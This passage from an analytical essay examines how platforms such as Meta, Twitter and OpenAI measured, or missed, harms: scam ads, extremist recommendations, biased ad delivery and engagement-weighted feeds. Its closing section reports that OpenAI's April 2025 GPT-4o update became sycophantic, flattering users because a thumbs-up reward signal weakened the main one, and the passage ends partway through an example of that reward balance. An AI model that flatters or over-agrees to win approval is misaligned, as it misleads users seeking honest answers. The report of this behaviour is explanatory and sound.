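Scammers pay platforms for their ads, whereas hate speech brings in little money directly. In November 2025, Reuters began publishing stories, based on internal Meta documents, that appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion of them a day.

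Before each ad auction, Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster. The company banned advertisers only if the software was at least 95 percent certain. Suppose the software correctly estimates that 1,000 advertisers each have an 80 percent chance of being fraudsters. Banning them all would stop about 800 fraudsters and shut out about 200 honest businesses. Under the 95 percent rule, all 1,000 could keep advertising.

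In 2024, Meta took a middle course and began charging likely scammers more to win ad auctions. Suppose these advertisers won 1,000 slots at $5 each before the penalty and 600 at $8 each after it. Users would see 40 percent fewer of their ads, but Meta's income from them would fall only from $5,000 to $4,800, and it could sell the other 400 slots to someone else. Stone said that tests of the actual policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. The policy was therefore an improvement, though Meta continued to sell ads to businesses that its own software had flagged as probable frauds.

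Meta would flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. The ad system also learned from clicks, so people who clicked on one scam ad were likely to see more. As in the example of the unlucky 1 percent, exposure was concentrated, here among the people most likely to fall for a scam.

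In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these, which would amount to about 5 million valid reports a year. The staff aimed to dismiss no more than 75 percent of valid reports in the future.

In one case that Reuters investigated, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. The account stayed online for weeks, and a former colleague who thought he was talking to her lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money.

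Even when Meta's staff examined a suspected scam, the company's rules often allowed it. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples, and staff concluded that only 23 percent broke its policies. The rest included offers of 80 percent off designer clothes and ads for fake concert tickets, which Meta said violated the spirit of the policy but not the letter. A prevalence figure based on those policies would have missed about three-quarters of the police's examples.

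### A limit on how much enforcement could cost

Firms often use guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse by more than a set margin when a team makes a change. At Meta, revenue was a guardrail for the team that vetted suspicious advertisers. According to a February 2025 document, in the first half of that year the team could not take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. A few months earlier, Meta had estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. The $135 million limit was about 4 percent of that amount, and it also had to cover revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

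Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that enforcement worked when the company allowed it to. Chinese firms can't reach people in China through Facebook, but they can advertise to people abroad. Meta calculated that 19 percent of its Chinese ad revenue in 2024, more than $3 billion, came from scams and other banned ads. That April, staff told the leaders of safety operations that the harm was growing and that addressing it needed significant investment. Meta set up a special team, which reduced the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year.

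Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. According to a document, the pause was due to a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16 percent of Chinese revenue. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had also briefly let in new Chinese ad agencies, so the end of the team may not explain the whole rebound. Still, the share of banned ads fell when Meta cracked down and rose when it stopped, so it is hard to argue that the company couldn't do better.

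In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts with special protections, whose ads could stay up while awaiting human review. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, but first checked that colleagues in charge of ad growth did not object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

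Meta also learned to look better on a measure that regulators used. Officials in Japan searched the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days. The documents describe this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads.

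Stone said the cleanup was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That did protect people from those ads. But once staff had cleaned up the searches that officials were known to make, the results were little guide to the ads that nobody had searched for. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which a company targeted a measure that officials used, rather than one of its own.

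Meta said the documents presented a selective view and the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. It did not give a corrected figure. The documents also contain evidence in Meta's favor, including a plan to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. After the first story, two US senators called for federal investigations. In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, which denied the allegations, and the European Commission said it had formally asked the company for information about scam ads.

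### Which signals came first

The software calculates an ad's fraud score before anyone has seen the ad. A complaint can come only after someone has seen it, and often only after they have lost money. Prevalence comes last, once reviewers have labeled enough views, and it covers only what the rules forbid.

A 2022 analysis at Meta found that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products, but that year the company still classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. A 2023 estimate found that Meta was rejecting 96 percent of valid reports, and an estimate of its revenue from scam ads followed in 2024. The first public account of the documents containing these findings came in November 2025, about three years after the earliest warning. Meta's revenue had kept growing during that time, partly because of the scams.

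Meta used fraud scores below 95 percent only to charge advertisers more, and it disregarded most complaints about scam messages. It had some reason to be careful with both, because bans at lower scores would hit more honest businesses and people can misuse complaints. But a company has options besides a ban or a higher price, such as holding an ad until the advertiser proves who they are. That would briefly delay honest businesses and make it much harder for a banned fraudster to return under a new name.

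In Meta's own tests, identity checks reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the countries that required them, although many of the blocked ads then ran elsewhere. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, and decided to check them only where the law required it. Checking only advertisers with suspicious scores would presumably cost much less.

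Counting user complaints takes less technology than calculating fraud scores. In early 2025, a Meta employee began publishing a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams that week. Colleagues praised the idea, but when Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports more than six months later, two were still active, and one of those was advertising unlicensed casinos.

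The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. When Béjar's team at Facebook began work on its reporting form for teenagers, 11 percent of the 13- and 14-year-olds who opened it finished it. After the team rewrote it in language developed with teenagers, 82 percent did, even though the new form had more steps. Complaints may therefore rise while harm is falling if a platform improves its form, and may fall while harm is rising if it hides the form or ignores what people send.

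Meta's main evidence of progress against scams is a 58 percent fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. The fall could mean that people saw fewer scams, or that they stopped reporting them because nothing happened when they did. Meta could find out by asking a random sample of users whether they had seen a scam that week, since people who have given up on reporting can still answer a survey.

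## What test accounts and outside audits found

Surveys find only the problems that people notice, remember and are willing to talk about. Researchers can avoid these limits by recording what a system delivers. One way is to open a test account and follow a fixed rule, such as accepting every recommendation. This shows what the system can do to one kind of user, but not how many real users have the same experience. Researchers can also use browser extensions or donated data to see what real people saw, but only those who volunteered. A firm's own staff can search every user's records, so they can also count how often something happens.

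### Carol and the QAnon recommendations

In 2019, a Facebook researcher set up an account for an invented user, Carol, and used it to follow Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* reports that Facebook recommended polarizing content within a day and conspiracy theories the next day. Within a week it suggested QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. By the second week, most of Carol's news feed was misleading or false.

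Facebook's internal report "Carol's Journey to QAnon" dates from July 2019, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. In the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen describes it as one of a series. She says the data scientist behind it also ran a test in India and another for a user with center-left interests. A different team used test accounts to check rumors that people interested in healthy eating were seeing posts about anorexia.

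Haugen said all these tests found the same rapid drift toward extreme content. But the test accounts had no friends, so no family photos appeared among the recommendations, and the researchers clicked on whatever Facebook offered, which few people do.

Facebook answered, correctly, that Carol was one hypothetical user. But the company could have searched its records for real new users who followed the same pages and counted how many got a QAnon recommendation in their first week. It could have done this before anyone invented Carol, since QAnon began in 2017. Haugen also recalled a finding from about 2016 that some 65 percent of people who joined neo-Nazi groups in Germany did so because Facebook had recommended the groups. If her memory is right, the company had a count of actual behavior about three years before the test account.

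Facebook also had warning signs about the groups it recommended. The report on Carol noted that several had markers of low quality, and Haugen said some of their administrators had already lost other groups for breaking the rules. Facebook could have used this information to filter its recommendations without new research.

The company says the study helped it decide to ban QAnon, which it did on October 6, 2020, according to the Daily Dot. That was about 15 months after the report. An employee who resigned in August 2020 wrote that the company had known for over a year how quickly its recommendations could lead people to conspiracy theories.

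Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that one QAnon supporter sent more than 377,000 group invitations in less than five months, or roughly 2,500 a day. Facebook partly addressed the problem before the 2020 election by limiting each user to 100 invitations a day, but it later removed the limit because groups were growing more slowly.

### Three weeks in India

The first test account was in India. According to The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*, a researcher opened it on February 4, 2019, and for three weeks followed every recommendation to join groups, watch videos and explore pages. BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news* describes the invented user as a 21-year-old woman in Jaipur, while the Times places her in Kerala.

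At first, the feed contained soft-core porn and other, more harmless posts. After an attack in Kashmir killed over 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan, the recommended groups filled with fake news, anti-Muslim posts and pictures of corpses. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their entire life.

Michigan Public's *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India* (2021) reports that the researcher conceded these weeks were not typical, but thought they showed how such content could take over during a crisis. That seems right. The test is a poor guide to an ordinary month in India, but a platform needs to know what it recommends in a crisis, when hateful rumors are most dangerous. India was already Facebook's largest market, and one employee could have run such accounts every month, which would also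 have given the company a calm period for comparison.

Facebook said the test led to a more rigorous analysis of its recommendations and contributed to product changes, but did not specify the changes. It introduced software to detect hate speech in Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020, but had none to detect incitement to violence in either language until 2021. According to News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, an internal summary from 2020 showed that 84 percent of the company's misinformation budget for language coverage went to the United States, which had less than 10 percent of Facebook's daily users.

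National averages can also hide such problems. According to Hindutva Watch, participants in 2019 meetings with the executive Chris Cox pointed out that big problems in parts of a country "may be lost at the country level". In West Bengal, as many as 40 percent of the most-viewed posts that staff sampled were fake or inauthentic.

### Which politicians Twitter amplified

Twitter had a much better tool than a test account. When it began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old version, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this holdout group, with nearly 2 million accounts active daily, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. They defined amplification as

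(share of the ranked group who saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

Zero means ranking made no difference, and 100 percent means it doubled the audience. The team applied this measure to posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, published between April and August 2020.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain, the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

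When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, however, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 100 different people on the chronological timeline and 200 on the ranked one. If the first party's politicians reach the same 200 people on the ranked timeline, the party's total audience stays at 200. If the second party's politicians reach separate groups of 200, its audience doubles from 200 to 400. An audit of individual accounts would find 100 percent amplification for every politician and miss that it was zero for the first party and 100 percent for the second.

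The true effects may be larger than measured, because people with the chronological timeline also saw posts that users of the ranked version had shared. The researchers did not establish why some parties were amplified more than others. Amplification is not harmful in itself, since a party may reach more people by writing posts they want to read.

Twitter could have done this audit about four years earlier, because the holdout group had existed since 2016 and the company was already using it to improve the ranking. Beyond that, it needed only lists of politicians' accounts and someone with a reason to do the audit.

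### What users wanted from their timelines

Huszár and colleagues measured who saw which posts, but not whether people wanted them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this a central question in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 US Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that each person's ranked timeline would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered survey questions about each post, in random order.

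The results below compare ranked with chronological posts, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more of the quality, or a better opinion, with ranking.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
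| Reader's opinion of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, politics | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people with the ranked timeline spent more time on the platform. An average of the survey answers would also have favored it slightly. The problem appears only in the answers about politics, where users preferred the chronological posts.

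Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-ranked one. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same, but posts from those opponents and attacks on the reader's own side became less common. A platform that ranked by survey answers might please its users but give them a more one-sided feed. The researchers largely avoided this by breaking ties between equally wanted posts in favor of those without hostility. However, they had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, far fewer than the thousands available to a platform.

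The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Their reactions to single posts may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months.

Twitter could have run this test at any time since 2016, with a more representative sample and without a browser extension. It could generate both timelines for any user and ask a few questions about the posts.

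### How an ad auction sorts people by sex and race

Outsiders can audit an advertising system by buying ads. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. To isolate the effect of an ad's content, they ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compared who saw each one.

Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using public voter records from North Carolina, which include it. They uploaded a list with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so a viewer's region indicated their race. For housing ads, they also ran the test with the regions swapped, so local tastes could not explain the result.

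In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber job ads, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver ads. The audience for some housing ads was over 72 percent Black, compared with about 51 percent for others. The researchers had not asked Facebook to favor any of these groups.

The auction's "total value" score explains how this can happen:

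total value = bid × estimated chance of the desired action + quality rating

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click on a lumber job ad with a quality rating of 0.05, and Facebook's model estimates that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women would click. The ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a male viewer and 0.15 for a female viewer. If the best competing ad is always worth 0.20, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Women never see the ad, even though they would have clicked half as often as men. In practice, competing ads and individual estimates vary, so the split is less extreme.

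Ali and colleagues also showed that the skew came from Facebook's predictions and not just from how people responded. They made photos so transparent that viewers saw only a white square, but software could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with hidden images of stereotypically male subjects reached audiences that were about 60 percent male, compared with about 45 percent for stereotypically female subjects. The visible versions gave similar results.

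An ad's budget also affected who saw it. With the same ad and the same target audience, men made up over 55 percent of the people reached on very small budgets and under 45 percent on large ones. This suggests that women were more expensive to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lost more of the auctions for them.

The study covered only ads that the researchers had designed, so it doesn't measure how skewed job and housing ads are on average. Facebook could have measured this, because it already had the breakdown by sex for every ad and could have estimated race from names and addresses, as it later did. Yet when the US housing department, HUD, accused the company of discrimination, Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the ad delivery system played a role.

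### The settlement and Meta's correction

The Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads on June 21, 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's case summary, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. For housing ads, it also stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

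This system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's actual audience|

Both shares are measured in impressions, meaning each time someone sees an ad. Suppose women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but 60 percent of the actual one. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10 percent, so Meta would have to shift 10 percent of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

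While an ad runs, Meta's software repeatedly measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the bid to correct it. In the lumber example, doubling the bid for women to $20 would make the ad worth 0.25 for them as well. The software does not receive each viewer's sex or race, but Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes for its overall measurements.

The parties agreed on targets in January 2023, almost four years after Ali and colleagues published their findings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays and the department approved, checks the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for housing ads with over 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024:

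| Share of ads with | Target (percent) | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10 percent or less | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Variance by sex of 5 percent or less | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Variance by estimated race of 10 percent or less | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Variance by estimated race of 5 percent or less | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta passed every test, and Guidehouse's calculations matched the company's exactly. Guidehouse had no individual records for the period and worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weak evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse used artificial data to examine how sampling and the estimates of race might affect the results.

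### What the compliance figures left out

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first fully independent test of Meta's correction in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the correction applied to one ad in each pair. They switched it on by labeling ads for things like golf, hair products and insurance as housing ads.

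The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the correction and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. The variance by sex was usually below 5 percent with or without the correction. The researchers did not know the true makeup of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. This makes the correction look better, because ads tend to be close to their own average. Still, ads for very different products reached similar audiences, which would be hard to explain if the system had no effect.

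Ads with the correction reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 percent more for each person reached. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups that the researchers were comparing saw less of the ad. If a real housing ad behaved the same way, the numbers would look fairer even though fewer people in every group had heard about the apartment.

Guidehouse could not have noticed this, because it received no information on costs and the settlement counts impressions, not people. As Imana and colleagues point out, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced by sex. The targets also give small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of impressions. Meta could therefore leave most impressions uncorrected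 and still meet the 81 percent target for race. The researchers did not show that Meta does this, but they recommend checking.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without correction. The test used a single ad, but it is a reason to doubt that the voluntary version works as well as the housing one. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta had cited the reviewer's approval of the housing system as an important step.

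Meta could have found the loss of reach before launch by running the same ads with and without the correction, as it does with other product changes. It could also have tested alternatives. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their recommenders and ad systems create. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. As with Guidehouse, the company pays the auditor, but the law entitles the auditor to all relevant data, which Guidehouse did not have.

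The auditor judges whether the platform complies with the law. An auditor could confirm, without opening a test account as a thirteen-year-old, that a company assessed the risks to teenagers and took measures against them. Audits are also yearly, so if a platform launches a harmful ranking change just after one audit period ends, the next auditor may not examine it for a year or more.

Article 40 may be more useful for early warning, because it lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks in the European Union. They could use the data to count how many new users get extreme recommendations in their first week. Nobody outside Facebook could do that when its recommendations were leading Carol's account toward QAnon.

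## Warnings from staff and expert testers at Facebook and OpenAI

Employees can look up data that outside researchers have to apply for or collect through test accounts, and they often know about a change before users do. Staff objected to Facebook's new feed ranking of January 2018 and to OpenAI's April 2025 update of ChatGPT while the main metrics for both looked good. Facebook took more than two years to undo the parts that worried staff most. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, though the version it restored had some of the same faults.

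### How Facebook scored a "meaningful" interaction

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and they had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an article based on the Haugen documents, that the company feared users would eventually leave. That November, the feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count.

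According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict which kind of feedback would make people post more. An internal note from December 2017 gives the points it settled on for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
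|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, for example one with at least five different words | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The survey supported this, because people cared more about who responded than about how they responded. It gave less support to the points for reshares, because many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

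The ranking software placed posts higher when it predicted they would earn many points. It also counted "downstream MSI", the comments and shares a post was likely to get as people passed it along.

Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments from friends earns 100 + (2 × 30) = 160 points. A post attacking a politician gets 10 likes and 20 angry reactions from friends, plus 30 long comments from arguing strangers. It earns 10 + (20 × 5) + (30 × 30 × 0.3) = 380 points. The formula did not depend on what a comment said, so a long insult from a stranger counted as much as nine likes from friends.

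Facebook tried three versions on samples of users before the launch. The change succeeded by the company's own measures, so managers had little reason to think anything was wrong. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased daily active users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly predicted, but a 2019 note described by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose.

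### What users, publishers and parties told the company

The first warning was about emoji reactions, which Facebook had counted as five likes each since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, quote an employee who suspected that favoring "controversial" posts might let in "more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently". A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

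In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That fall, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The comments alone earned the post 144,000 points if they were all long and came from strangers.

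Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year. Facebook's staff checked his claim against their own data. A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't prove that the anger caused the clicks, because widely seen posts tend to get more clicks and more comments of every kind. But the pattern did show publishers a way to profit from annoying their readers. The memo compared such posts to fast food, whose "short term value is not worth the long-term cost".

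In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported on a trip to Europe, where several political parties had told them that the 2018 change had made politics worse. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

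Outside data from Poland support only part of this. The Polish firm Sotrender found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018 (Washington Post article carried in Stars and Stripes, 2021). However, one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, seemed to turn negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the nastier campaigning happened elsewhere. The evidence that the rewards for negative posts changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the parties' behavior did. The big parties also had a motive to blame Facebook, since smaller radical rivals were doing well there. The far-right Confederation party had no complaints about the algorithm.

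Facebook could react quickly when a metric it cared about fell. In April 2018, it found that the new ranking was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and more recommended video. Facebook also received the complaints about anger that year, but no fall in daily users accompanied them.

### Why the holdout surveys looked harmless

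Facebook had kept a holdout group off the new ranking, and the results looked mildly positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal document from 2018 reporting that the change increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 percent. Another survey that year asked 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between those in a six-month holdout group and the rest.

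These results may be consistent with the summer surveys, despite seeming to contradict them. Answers to broad questions rarely reflect the effect of a ranking change, and one change can have good and bad effects on the same person. According to an internal memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. A user might see more of her sister's photos and more political quarrels, and still give the same overall rating.

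Like other experiments on users, the holdout comparison also missed any change in what publishers and parties posted, because both groups saw those posts. Suppose attacks made up 10 percent of the political posts people saw before the change. Parties then double the share of attacks in their posts, so the holdout group sees 20 percent, and the new ranking doubles that to 40 percent for everyone else. The experiment shows an increase of 20 percentage points, but the actual increase is 30.

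A conversation with a party's social media manager was better evidence about that part of the harm than a survey of 100,000 users, because the manager could describe what her team had changed and why. Her 80 percent estimate may have been wrong, but Facebook could have checked it by labeling a few hundred of the party's posts from before and after January 2018.

### How Facebook reduced the weights

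In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In April 2019, it introduced a way to demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, though the documents do not make clear how or where it used this. By July, staff were proposing that several reactions, including "angry", count for no more than a like, or for nothing. The company rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions.

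Some staff had a reasonable argument for that caution. They pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A platform that gives anger less weight may bury a true report of police violence along with the lies. But Facebook had already made a choice about anger by counting an angry reaction as several likes, and returning its weight to one like would have treated the two equally.

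In 2020, further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and in September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. According to a planning document from July, staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable".

Afterwards, according to Merrill and Oremus, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. The company's figures suggest that activity held steady because angry reactions added little to most posts' scores. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions earned only about 3 percent as many points as likes. They mattered mainly for posts that drew many of them, which were often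 harmful. Facebook could probably have learned this in 2019 by testing the proposal it rejected.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that coverage of these documents made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger for a boost. The objection is fair, because Facebook gave "love" the same five points, and people used it about 25 times as often as "angry". The formula could still produce an angrier feed without anyone intending it.

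Facebook was slower to change the weight on reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", in which the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. Early tests then showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts about politics and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, gave Zuckerberg a plan to extend the change to other subjects. He was open to a test, but she wrote in an April 2020 memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

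This condition made any effective fix difficult to approve. Stepanov's colleagues were arguing that MSI counted harmful interactions as good ones, so removing those interactions would normally lower MSI. Facebook could have asked users which conversations they valued, and a better test would have been whether the change reduced those.

In 2021, Facebook went further for political posts and removed all the weight its ranking gave to predicted comments and shares, according to a document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such an exception depends on software that can recognize political posts. One reason given in an internal Facebook proposal to drop downstream shares from the ranking of all content was that the software missed many political posts in countries at risk of violence.

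### Facebook's defence of the change

Facebook responded to the criticism in a memo to employees, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, in the fall of 2021, shortly before Haugen appeared on television. It argued that the 2018 change was based on internal and external research showing that contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It added that polarization began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some other countries where many people use Facebook. Facebook conceded that the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but said it had tools to remove hateful content and limit the spread of other problem posts.

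Those tools did not always work. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored up to a billion. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score, but this made no difference to a post that scored a billion, because it still had half a billion points.

Meta later cited experiments that outside academics had run with it during the 2020 US election. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to the evidence that its platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarization. Stroud, one of the researchers, told Platformer in *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* that the papers' conclusions did not support all of Meta's statements.

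Staff argued in their memos that Facebook's ranking formula rewarded publishers and parties for provoking people. Neither the history of polarization nor a comparison between users in 2020 refutes this. Facebook is probably right to reject the broader claim that the formula divided America, but its later decisions support the staff. Lars Backstrom, who ran feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

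### ChatGPT learns to flatter

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. By the next day everyone had the new version, which was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

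A small example with invented scores shows how the balance can tip. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total that comes from the thumbs signal, the two rewards are

frank answer: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w

flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

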